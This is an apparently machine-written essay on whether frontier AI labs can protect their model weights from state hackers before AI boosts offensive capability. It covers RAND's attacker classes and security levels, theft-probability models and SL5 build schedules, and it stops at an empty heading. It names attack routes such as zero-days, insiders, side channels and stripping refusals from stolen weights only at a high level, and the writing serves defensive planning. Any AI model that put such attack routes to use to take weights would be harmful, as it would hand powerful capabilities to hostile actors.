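# Whether AI labs can secure their model weights before AI-enabled state hacking arrives

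## What has to be protected, from whom, and how protection is measured

Weight security is the part of computer security that deals with the theft of the files that make up a trained AI model. Potential thieves range from hobbyists to the intelligence services of the largest states. AI companies have always had a commercial reason to guard these files. As models grew more capable in fields such as hacking and biotechnology, researchers and governments began to treat theft as a national security matter too, and to ask whether a private company could keep out a determined foreign state.

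### What the weights are

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, a computer adjusts them in many tiny steps until the model predicts its training data well. The weights then contain what the model has learned, and they are stored as ordinary data on a disk. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose framework for weight security is widely used, estimated that the leading models of the time were a few terabytes each and expected them to grow. That much data fits on a portable drive. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and because copying leaves the original in place, the owner may never notice the theft.

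The weight files contain the results of nearly all the expensive work of building a model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the RAND study's lead author estimated that a thief saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more once talent and infrastructure are counted.

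The thief still has to pay for computing power to run the model. In 2024 this cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words, though a state that wanted to run a stolen model at its maker's scale would need data centres to match. A thief also needs to know the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many engineers know. An attacker might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

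With those things, the thief can use the model without its maker's restrictions. Much of a lab's protection consists of accounts it can close, filters on questions and answers, and staff who watch for abuse, none of which come with the files. The model's trained refusals do, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with further training. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a similar argument from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Theft has the same effect, except that only one state gets the model.

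Besides its weights, a lab has to protect the techniques and know-how behind its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines these secrets, which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Stolen weights can also reveal some of them. Weights are easier to defend because a lab can keep them in a few guarded places, which it cannot do with what its researchers know.

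The weights' size also helps protect them. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours over a connection that carries a billion bits per second, but about six months over one physically limited to a million. A lab that can force all outgoing traffic through a slow enough channel has a long time to catch a thief. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this approach. Some thought it extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate use, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive to normal work.

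### RAND's framework: attackers and routes

This section takes its vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study already cited. The researchers wanted AI companies and policymakers to be able to say what a given set of protections would achieve and against whom, so they interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six government specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts with experience at frontier AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

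The team first sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which describe operations rather than organisations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in July 2026.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
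| OC3 | Crime syndicates; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state services, standard operation | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top priority | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

An OC5 operation has ten times the people of an OC4 operation and a hundred times the money. It also draws on infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, and on powers no company has, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The top countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets, so whether a lab faces one depends on how highly some government prioritizes its weights.

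Nevo and colleagues list 38 routes an attacker could take, or attack vectors, in nine categories that cover software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, extortion, tampered equipment from suppliers, physical break-ins and even military takeover. The team counted a route if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. An attacker usually needs only one open route, so a lab that defends well against hackers can still lose its weights through a bribed employee.

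The experts then helped score each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent.

Zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, show how the scores work. Even a fully updated system is open to them. A crime syndicate (OC3) already scores 4 for finding and exploiting a single zero-day, not far behind a state. The difference is larger when the attacker needs ready access to many of them. OC3 then scores 2 (a 20 to 40 percent chance), OC4 scores 4 (60 to 80 percent) and OC5 scores 5. An attacker with a large stock can use a different flaw on each barrier it meets, which RAND gives as a reason for requiring several independent barriers at the higher levels of protection. The scores also show why AI matters so much to weight security.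 If a model can find zero-days at low cost, they become less scarce, which reduces the advantage that states have over syndicates and that top-priority operations have over standard ones.

### The five security levels

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes the protections of those below it. A defence against a route of attack usually first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on that route. For example, attackers up to OC3 score 1 on side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from sources such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. OC4 attackers score 2, so the first protection against emissions appears at SL4.

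SL1 requires ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication, access logs and fairly regular software updates. It should stop amateurs.

SL2 requires an organisation to follow industry best practice throughout, keep the weights encrypted and on servers, and monitor every copy. It should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target, but it does not cover dishonest employees.

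SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders. Staff can reach the weights only through narrow software interfaces that make copying difficult, more than one person must approve sensitive access, and two independent layers of defence protect the weights.

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state services. At critical points, the lab no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware. Dedicated hardware limits how fast data can leave, and the processors shield the weights even while they are in use, a technique called confidential computing. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

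SL5 is the security level meant to withstand top-priority state operations. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights are air-gapped, meaning their network has no outside connection. Nobody has unsupervised access, and engineers verify key hardware by mathematical proof. Physical and personnel protection matches what the US government requires for top secret intelligence, and the system has eight independent layers of security.

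RAND's wording is more cautious at the top of the scale. A system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. An air gap does not protect a system completely, because people still carry equipment and data across it. Nevo and colleagues give an OC4 operation a score of 2 and an OC5 operation a score of 4 for getting digital access to an air-gapped network.

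A model that answers customers' questions over the internet cannot be air-gapped. In 2024 RAND judged it infeasible to protect such a model against the most capable states, and thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. Later designs address parts of the problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an air-gapped network for training, research and a lab's internal use of its models. The weights stay in separate enclaves inside the network, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to hold even if the other defences fail. For models in service, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites with one-way data links, with the drawbacks of limited connectivity and fixed software.

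### How far to trust the numbers

The scores are summaries of expert opinion, not measured probabilities. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and the team settled on what it calls a "center of mass" of their views. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. Ready access to many zero-days, the example above, was among the routes they disagreed on most.

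A score gives only the chance that one operation completes one useful step towards the weights, against an average technology company with SL1 protection. A full theft usually takes several steps, which lowers the odds, though a state may raise them by trying many times. If each attempt independently had a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 83 percent.

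The experts disagreed more deeply about the levels themselves. Some believed that SL3 would withstand every attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, labs are much closer to safety than the scale implies. If the second is right, even SL5 would not make them safe from OC5 operations. Public evidence can hardly settle the matter, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nevo and colleagues conclude, surely rightly, that a count of detected attacks would underestimate what states can do.

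The scores are also estimates for 2024. Nevo and colleagues marked the attack routes they thought could change very quickly, among them social engineering (tricking people into giving access), password cracking and attacks on AI software. They did not mark the search for zero-days, now one of the skills that AI developers and governments watch most closely. Such changes expose a weakness in using the levels as a fixed target, because each level is defined by the attacker a lab can stop, and the measures listed under it are an estimate of what stopping that attacker takes. If AI lets a team of 100 do what once took 1,000, a lab can keep every measure in place and still drop a level.

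### The two dates

Whether labs can secure their weights in time depends on two dates. The security date is when a lab can withstand a top-priority state operation against its weights, which in RAND's terms means actually reaching SL5, not just satisfying a checklist. This date can differ between labs, and within a lab it can come earlier for an internal research model than for one that serves the public.

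The offence date is when AI begins to give a state attacker a large, usable increase in its ability to breach hardened targets, meaning networks whose owners have invested heavily in defence. A high score on a hacking test does not show that this date has arrived, since a test network may be far easier to breach than a real one. The existence of a powerful model does not show it either if no hostile state can get hold of the model.

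If the offence date comes before the security date, the time between them is the exposed period. For example, if the offence date were mid-2027 and the security date were the end of 2029 (both dates are invented), the exposed period would last two and a half years. If the security date comes first, there is no exposed period in this sense.

The term does not imply that labs are safe until the offence date. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times account from two people familiar with the matter, who said security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3. A capable state could therefore have a good chance against either company with the people and tools it already has. AI would reduce the resources an attempt takes, so more states could try, and more often. Each further month of the period allows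 more attempts, and a lab cannot take back a copy once one succeeds. It therefore matters which of the two dates comes first, and by how much.

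## Theory: why a stronger model raises both the motive and the means for theft

### The chance of a theft during the exposed period

The danger of an exposed period depends on how long it lasts and how often a state could succeed during it. Call its length W, in years, and let h be the yearly rate of successful theft. If h stays constant, the chance that a lab gets through a short slice of time without a theft is about 1 minus h times the length of the slice. Multiplying the chances for all the slices gives exp(−hW), the chance of getting through the whole period. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

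1 − exp(−hW).

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Case | W (years) | h (per year) | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 0.3 | 45% |
| The lab finishes half a year earlier | 1.5 | 0.3 | 36% |
| Partial measures halve the rate from the start | 2 | 0.15 | 26% |
| Partial measures halve the rate after six months | 2 | 0.3, then 0.15 | 31% |

The chance of theft depends only on the product of h and W, so cutting the rate by a quarter lowers it as much as cutting the period by a quarter. Partial measures that lower h from 0.3 to 0.225 would help as much as finishing half a year earlier. They could even justify some delay to the full build. If they halved the rate but pushed the security date back by half a year, the chance of a theft would still fall from 45 to 31 percent. Partial measures can therefore reduce the risk more than a modestly earlier finish,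 provided they work against the attacker in question. RAND published a list of urgent measures and considered most of them feasible, but we can only guess how far they would lower h for a top-priority state operation.

Past thefts do not give a value for h either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Since a theft may go unnoticed, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the rate is low.

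The rates at different labs also add up, since a state may be content with any of several similar models. The security engineer Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes rough parity between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If each of the three had a rate of 0.1, the total would again be 0.3. If one lab then halved its rate, the chance of at least one theft over two years would fall only from 45 to 39 percent. Partial measures do much more good if all the leading labs adopt them.

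### Why motive and means multiply

Progress in AI can raise h in two ways. A model that finds software flaws quickly gives a foreign intelligence service a strong motive to steal it, because the service could use it against all its other targets. Once the service can use a model of similar ability, however it got access, it also has a better means of breaching the labs themselves.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, show how the two combine. In their model, a defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing the damage after a breach. The attacker sees these defences and decides how hard to search for a flaw. Let m be the rate at which the defender finds flaws and μ the rate at which it shuts out an intruder. For the attacker, v is the gain per unit of time inside the system, r is the rate of discovery per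 unit of effort, and c is the cost of that effort. Attacking stops being worthwhile once

mμ ≥ vr/c.

Motive (v) and means (r) are multiplied, so if a new model doubles both, the defender needs four times as much protection, for example by finding flaws twice as fast and shutting out intruders twice as fast.

Below the threshold, the attacker's chance of getting in first is 1 − √(mμc/vr). If a lab's defences are just good enough to deter an attack, doubling v alone raises that chance from zero to 29 percent, and doubling both v and r raises it to 50 percent.

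Majumdar and Chavan considered attacks on AI systems in general, such as malicious prompts, where the attacker gains only until the defender repairs the flaw. Stolen weights keep their value after the repair. Replacing the stream of gains with a single prize B changes the condition to m ≥ Br/c. Motive and means still multiply, but a fast response no longer reduces the prize. Responding fast helps only while the files are still being transferred out, which is another reason to slow outgoing traffic.

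A more valuable model also gives its owner a stronger reason to protect it. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expects labs to tighten security once their models greatly speed up AI research. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, though, this reaction only partly makes up for the added danger. With the speed of repair held fixed, full deterrence is worth buying only if each unit of flaw-finding costs no more than Lc/(2vr), where L is the defender's loss per unit of time and r is the attacker's productivity. This limit stays the same if L and v rise in proportion, but doubling r halves it.

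The L that guides a company's spending is also too low from a country's point of view. An essay from IFP, an American policy think tank, points out that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromise, and that a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't will fall behind them. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants in a January 2026 workshop worried that security at the leading companies was lagging behind the growing strategic value of their weights.

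### How attackers get the uplift

A state's motive for theft can grow as soon as it learns that a lab has a powerful new model, but its means grow only when it can use a model that strong, after a delay called the diffusion lag. A state can get such a model in four main ways.

The quickest way for an attacker to get a model is to misuse a public service. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 and named GTG-1002 as a qualitative change in hacking with AI. Misusing a service gives the attacker a current model, but the attacker has to get past the company's safeguards, which Rescorla rates as modestly effective.

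Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its developer's control. Attackers can also train it further for hacking without the developer's knowledge. But the best open models have trailed the best closed ones. *Sovereign by necessity?*, which discusses the Chinese model Kimi K3, describes the remaining gap on cyber tasks as real but narrowing.

A state with a strong AI industry can instead use a domestic model. According to Rescorla, the best Chinese models have historically lagged the leading ones by six months to a year, and a government may have access to unpublished versions.

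The fourth way is an earlier theft, which gives the attacker a leading model to use without supervision. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that stolen weights could speed up cyberattacks while countermeasures take longer to deploy. One theft could make later thefts more frequent, including at other labs. The formula still gives the chance of a first theft, but it would understate how many follow.

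### When the coupling weakens

If a lab withholds its strongest model, attackers cannot misuse it through a public service, so the means for theft grow more slowly, but the motive may grow faster. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, counts an unreleased model among the more valuable things to steal, especially if it speeds up AI research. A state would have weaker tools for stealing such a model, but no legal way to get the same benefit. The delay also helps defenders only if they use it to secure their systems. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), written after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, argues that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and attention from upgrading vulnerable systems.

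Defenders who get the model first can remove flaws before attackers find them. Rescorla notes that Mozilla had early access to Mythos and reported that the model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. When both sides have similar tools, he expects attackers to find many of the same flaws and exploit them before patches are in place. IFP also expects attackers to adopt new tools faster, because defenders have to evaluate, approve and coordinate changes to important systems.

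In the long run, defenders may benefit because software contains a finite number of flaws. Majumdar and Chavan prove a version of this claim. Suppose a system has N flaws, each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given remaining flaw, and repairs work and last. The defender then fixes every flaw with probability at least 1 − δ within ln(N/δ)/ε rounds, rounded up. With 10,000 flaws and a 5 percent chance per round (invented figures), 277 rounds are enough to be 99 percent sure that none remain, which is about nine months at one round a day. A stronger model that doubled the chance per round would halve the time.

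If the system keeps growing, however, there may always be another flaw open, even though each one eventually gets fixed. A frontier lab is closer to this case, because its researchers constantly change the software and, according to IFP, the code can run to billions of lines.

Other theoretical work is also mixed. In the model from *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers aim their own AI at whatever defences they meet, and each unit of spending on defensive AI buys less protection as they adapt. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recounts earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe in which growing investment by both sides can eventually favour the defender.

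Unlike most defenders, the leading labs can use their own model as soon as it is ready, while attackers must wait for similar capabilities to reach them. This advantage helps most with software flaws and much less against bribery, extortion or tampered equipment.

The link between motive and means could also weaken if the main reason to steal a model is to automate AI research. Banerjee doubts several other motives, because a thief would struggle to undercut the original company's prices and stolen weights contain only some of its research secrets. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, a stolen model adds little to what everyone already has. But a model that made its owner's AI research five times faster could help a lagging country overtake the leader. The motive for theft could then rise sharply without any improvement in hacking.

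In practice, the two abilities are hard to separate. Automated AI research consists largely of writing, running and debugging software, and finding flaws in software draws on the same skills. Rescorla notes that many abilities of general-purpose models, including finding vulnerabilities, appear without training aimed at them specifically. A focus on research would therefore weaken the link between motive and means but probably not break it.

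### Whether the rate jumps or rises smoothly

So far we have assumed that h is constant, but it probably isn't. The benefit of finishing earlier depends on how h changes over time. Suppose h is 0.1 in the first year and 0.5 in the second. The chance of a theft over two years is still 45 percent, but finishing half a year earlier now cuts it to 30 percent, because the lab avoids the most dangerous months. If h starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.1, the same early finish cuts the chance only to 42 percent, and measures that work immediately are much more valuable.

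The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues that recent gains in hacking ability follow long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. Even so, h could rise steeply, because a theft depends on many steps going right. If an AI agent has a 70 percent chance of completing each of ten steps, independently of the others, it completes all ten about 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it completes all ten about 35 percent of the time.

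Defences can also fail abruptly as attacks gradually increase. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software flaws that attract more and more attackers until the defender finds and patches them. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows at a slower rate than both the defender's discovery of flaws and its capacity to clear its queue of patches. In the paper's example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, the defender's discovery and patching rates are 0.25 and 0.20, and each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. When AI doubles the abilities of both sides, attacker growth rises to 0.55, above the discovery rate of 0.50, and the average becomes infinite because a few flaws go unpatched for very long.

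That result depends on Cosandal and colleagues doubling only the rate at which attackers arrive, and not the rate at which they finish and leave. Growth is the first rate minus the second, so if both doubled, growth would be 0.30 and the average would stay finite. The example also involves many attackers, whereas weight theft may involve a single state. Still, the more general point holds that near such a threshold, a small change in ability can cause a large change in risk.

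States also choose when to strike. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when the owner of an exploit, a working method of attacking a flaw, should use it. Using it now risks revealing it, while waiting risks someone else finding and patching the flaw. In one example, a die roll from 1 to 6 sets the stakes each year, gains lose 10 percent of their value for each year they are delayed, and using the exploit halves the chance that it still works the next year. If an unused exploit has only a 10 percent chance of lasting the year, the owner should use it whatever the stakes. If an unused exploit is certain to last, the owner should wait for stakes of 4 or higher.

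When Axelrod and Iliev wrote, a state could hold a hidden flaw unused fairly safely. They cite evidence that, over three years, others independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two major browsers. AI could make rediscovery more common. Rescorla mentions software maintainers who already receive duplicate reports from researchers using AI tools. If a state expects defenders to find its hidden flaws soon, it has a reason to use them at once, and a newly trained model of great value would be an obvious target. Theft attempts may therefore come in bursts, even if hacking ability rises smoothly. A burst could come just as defenders begin to search their own systems with AI, before they have finished fixing the flaws.

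### Whether any lab could hold off a state's top priority

Labs may never reach a security date. One way to state the goal is that an attempt to steal the weights should fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years, even if it is one of a leading state's three most prized cyber operations of the year. In the formula above, this means a rate of about 0.05 to 0.11. Sceptics object that if a file is in constant use, the only reliable way to achieve this is not to create the file.

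Critics argue that RAND's list leaves out some ordinary methods of espionage. They expect managers to refuse full isolation and a trusted supply chain because both would badly disrupt the lab, then install something weaker and treat it as equivalent. They also argue that formal security levels tend to measure how well an organisation enforces its rules, which can have gaps even when perfectly enforced. They therefore think it makes more sense to prepare for what happens after a theft, although a company that did so would have to admit that its protection will probably fail.

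Part of the disagreement is about how much effort the attacker would make. If a state considered the theft as important as its own survival, its effort could far exceed an OC5 operation, and almost no defence of a working computer system would be credible. The distinction between an OC5 operation and this larger effort may not last, because a model that greatly accelerated AI research could attract an effort larger than any past cyber operation. A lab that reached SL5 might then soon need stronger security.

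Definitions of success also vary widely. Dean counts a lab as secure at a given level if it has a 95 percent chance of resisting a matching attempt to steal the weights within two months. If a state made a new attempt every two months, with independent results, a lab that just met this standard would have a 46 percent chance of at least one theft over two years. This is a yearly rate of about 0.3, three to six times the rate the two-year goal allows.

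Brundage gives the fullest reply to the sceptics in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He grants that attackers need to succeed only once, that the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's Natanz uranium plant despite serious precautions, and that no company could tolerate a measure that halved the speed of its research. But he argues that the weights are a narrow target to defend. They are very large, and almost nobody who uses a model, including most of a lab's own researchers, needs direct access to them. A lab could keep them in something like a vault, with well-understood channels for questions and answers.

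He cites as precedents nuclear weapons, which states keep both usable and well guarded, and the private keys that underpin internet security, which are worth billions and routinely used. Neither comparison fits closely. A private key is tiny and performs one simple operation inside a dedicated device, while a model's weights occupy many processors running complicated software that changes often. Stealing a warhead also removes it from its store, whereas a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place. Weights are more like a bomb design, which spies stole from the Manhattan Project, though weights are far too large to memorise. The precedents show that strong protection can coexist with use, but not that a lab could achieve it soon or at a bearable cost.

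Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than recreating it, which is a more modest aim than perfect security. Majumdar and Chavan's model uses the same logic of deterrence, in which a higher cost of attack lowers the protection a defender needs. This deterrent is less effective against a state that cannot build an equivalent model at any price, or cannot build one in time.

Preventing theft could also create risks. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) agrees that perfect security is impossible, but adds that a state which cannot steal its rival's work may turn to military force. Theft was among the most common moves in the war games that *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes. The games are suggestive evidence at most, because players do not face the risks that real governments do, but planners should not assume that a state will give up if it cannot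 steal the weights.

If the sceptics are right, the exposed period has no end, and at any fixed rate of theft above zero, the chance of a theft approaches certainty over time. Lowering the rate is still useful because it delays the first theft, and most models become less worth stealing as rivals and open-weight developers catch up. At an invented rate of 0.3 thefts a year, a lab would wait 3.3 years on average for the first theft and have a 78 percent chance of one within five years. Halving the rate would raise the average wait to 6.7 years and lower the five-year chance to 53 percent. The delay matters most for a model that speeds up AI research, since a thief who gets one early can use it to build the next model.

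## Engineering schedules for the highest security levels

When a lab can secure its model weights depends on how long SL5 takes to build. The few planners who have given public estimates agree that the work takes years, but they rarely explain how they arrived at a figure.

### RAND's one year and five years

RAND listed eight measures for leading AI companies to take urgently, and judged most of them feasible within about a year if a company gave them priority. RAND said companies should plan specifically against theft of the weights, gather all copies onto a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and harden the software through which everyone else uses the model. They should also run a programme against insider threats, build several layers of defence, and hire outsiders to attack their systems as a real adversary would. RAND considered the eighth measure, confidential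 computing, achievable in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

Most of these measures belong to SL2 and SL3, so a lab that completed them would still be far from SL5. RAND says the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". It offered five years only as an example, and meant it to cover installation as well as development. People often repeat the figure without the qualifications. For example, the summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives it as five years of research and development.

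RAND's summary and main chapters give no separate time estimate for SL4. Some SL4 measures, such as hardware limits on outgoing data, may require changes to data centre setup, so SL4 presumably takes longer than the urgent list but less time than SL5.

The five years run from when a lab starts work, not from the report's publication in 2024, so a lab that began in mid-2026 would finish in mid-2031 rather than in 2029. RAND advised any organisation that needs several levels within a few years to begin the slowest parts of the higher levels while still working on the lower ones. It avoided measures that need new research, so the estimate covers difficult engineering rather than scientific discoveries. Even so, it said that SL5 was not possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies.

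### The proposal for a national sprint

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, proposed a government programme to start the slow work, with the White House coordinating the defence, intelligence, energy and commerce agencies over the following two to three years. That period covers only the coordination. Nevo gives no date for a finished SL5 data centre, and parts of the plan have to happen in sequence.

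Government agencies would first study whether such a data centre is feasible, including whether they could convert an existing one. They would then build small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch. The pilots would test the technology, train staff, and provide emergency hosting for any model found after training to need the strongest protection. Full-scale construction, costing tens of billions of dollars, would follow only if the pilots succeeded. In an invented example, a one-year study, a year and a half of pilots and a three-year build would take five and a half years in total.

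Nevo's immediate goal is to give the country tools for SL5 that it could deploy quickly if needed. This slows AI companies only slightly in the meantime, which makes the proposal easier to accept. But the sprint could therefore succeed while every lab's weights remained exposed.

### The SL5 Standard's target

The most specific target comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. It brings together security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data centre operators. In version 0.1 of their standard, Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 available to labs by 2028 or 2029, and to let a lab switch it on within six months of choosing to. The security date is then

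date the option is ready + time the lab takes to decide + time to switch it on.

If the option to adopt SL5 is ready at the end of 2028 and a lab decides at once to use it, the lab reaches SL5 in mid-2029. If it waits a year for proof that it needs such expensive protection, it reaches SL5 in mid-2030. Delay is quite likely, because SL5 slows research in a competitive industry.

The target seems to be based on when labs will need SL5 rather than on how long the tasks will take. In *Security*, a talk given two months after the task force began, Thiergart (2025) set a goal of three years but argued that the work needed to be done in one or two. He estimated that it was already about three years late. The standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028 and gives no duration for any single component. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security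 and Technology, which hosts the project, says that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research.

The standard excludes models that serve the public, so the date does not apply to them. Version 0.1 covers only measures that a lab must plan years ahead, and leaves most others to existing government rules for secret data.

Because teams can work on many of these measures at once, the total time depends mainly on the slowest one. If the buildings took three years, the chips four and the vetting one and a half (these figures are also invented), everything would be ready after four years, and finishing the buildings a year early would not help. A delay in any one part can also delay the whole project. If five parts each had an independent 80 percent chance of finishing on time, there would be only a 33 percent chance that all five did.

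### Buildings

Under the standard, every computer on the SL5 network sits in a "Red Zone" built to the rules for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that blocks sound and radio signals. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and every pipe, duct and power line through the shell needs protection. Racks that handle the weights also need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. The same rules apply wherever staff connect to the network, so a lab with researchers in San Francisco needs secure offices there too.

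The lead time comes from choosing a site, designing the shell and building it. Meanwhile, the lab can vet staff and prepare software. But it must plan the shielding from the start, because shielding affects the layout of the walls, power and cooling. Adding it to a working data centre would probably mean shutting down and rebuilding large parts of the site. Few existing sites are likely to have shielding. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, finds that current standards rarely recommend enough control of emissions outside classified settings.

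Planners disagree about how much existing infrastructure a lab could reuse. Nevo wants agencies to look for sites worth converting. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, see limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose site. They worked backwards from the losses a state could cause to a special-purpose data centre with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what comes in. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions. Such a site might be quicker to secure than a full research network because it does much less, but a lab could hardly use it to develop its next model.

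Designers also lack a settled specification. Thiergart and colleagues have yet to decide how much shielding the racks need, whether an enclave requires its own rack, room or building, and how to separate shared power and cooling. They are also unsure whether having a company's own security chief certify its buildings, as the draft provides, gives meaningful assurance.

Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, put the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3 on the agenda of a July workshop. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, NIST's own draft publication on AI data centres is voluntary and lays the groundwork for later guidelines. A lab that builds now may have to alter its buildings when the rules change, but waiting for the final rules would delay its work.

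### Weight enclaves

The enclaves that hold the weights require less construction than the buildings around them, but they change how researchers work. All training, fine-tuning and direct use of a protected model happen inside an enclave. Nobody can write and run code interactively there, because the machines accept only programs that have been tested and cryptographically signed. The lab must therefore decide which software it needs, remove the rest, and create a release process quick enough for research.

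Engineers can do much of this work on existing machines while builders work on the site. Anthropic, for example, has already prototyped an isolated research environment. The limit on outgoing data needs more thought, because it also limits the model's useful output. If an enclave can send out a million bits per second and each token takes 32 bits, it can send about 31,000 tokens a second. That is enough for about 600 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each, but a lab that wants to automate its research may need many thousands.

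Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only results, or sending out plans for weaker models to carry out. Both would be easier to adopt before a lab has built its research tools around unrestricted access. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how low the limit on outgoing data should be.

The limit also has to cover every route by which weights could leave. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, warns that thieves could move weights through hidden channels or the separate networks that administrators use to manage machines. Checkpoints, the copies of the model that a training run saves so that it can resume after a failure, are another risk. The Foundation for American Innovation describes them as portable and finds that existing standards do not protect them sufficiently.

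Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, which conflicts with training spread across several sites. The wider SL5 network can connect distant buildings through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. One of the standard's main open questions is whether even that can protect a long-distance link against a leading state.

### Accelerators

The accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, may well determine the whole schedule. Normally a host computer gives an accelerator its data and programs, and an attacker who controls the host may be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. The standard requires the accelerator to receive the weights encrypted and block the host from its memory before decrypting them. After its calculations, the accelerator must encrypt the results before restoring the host's access. It must also encrypt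 what it sends to other accelerators, reject unsigned code, prove its identity and resist physical tampering.

Current chips offer only some of the protections needed at the highest security levels. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the host's processor to isolate memory, and that commercial designs do not try to stop physical attacks. Current chips also cannot stop a host from combining permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the chip checks that operations run in an approved order. A lab could instead merge operations into larger blocks and verify that no block leaks data, alone or in combination with others. The lab could do this without the chip maker's help, but it would add complexity. It is uncertain whether either method would work for everything a lab does with its models.

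Chip makers can't add security features to the silicon after they send the finished design to the factory, so labs have to negotiate for those features while the basic design is still open. Nvidia introduced Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. Hopper was its first generation to offer confidential computing as a main feature. At that pace, a feature that misses one generation may be delayed by about two years.

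If we assume that a new chip takes three years from basic design to mass production, chips built to requirements agreed at the end of 2026 would reach data centres at the end of 2029, the latest date in the task force's target. Thiergart and colleagues list the timely supply of suitable accelerators as an open question. A lab could improve its security sooner by using the best chips on sale and relying more heavily on guards, shielding and data limits, but it might not reach SL5 that way.

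### Vetting and two-person rules

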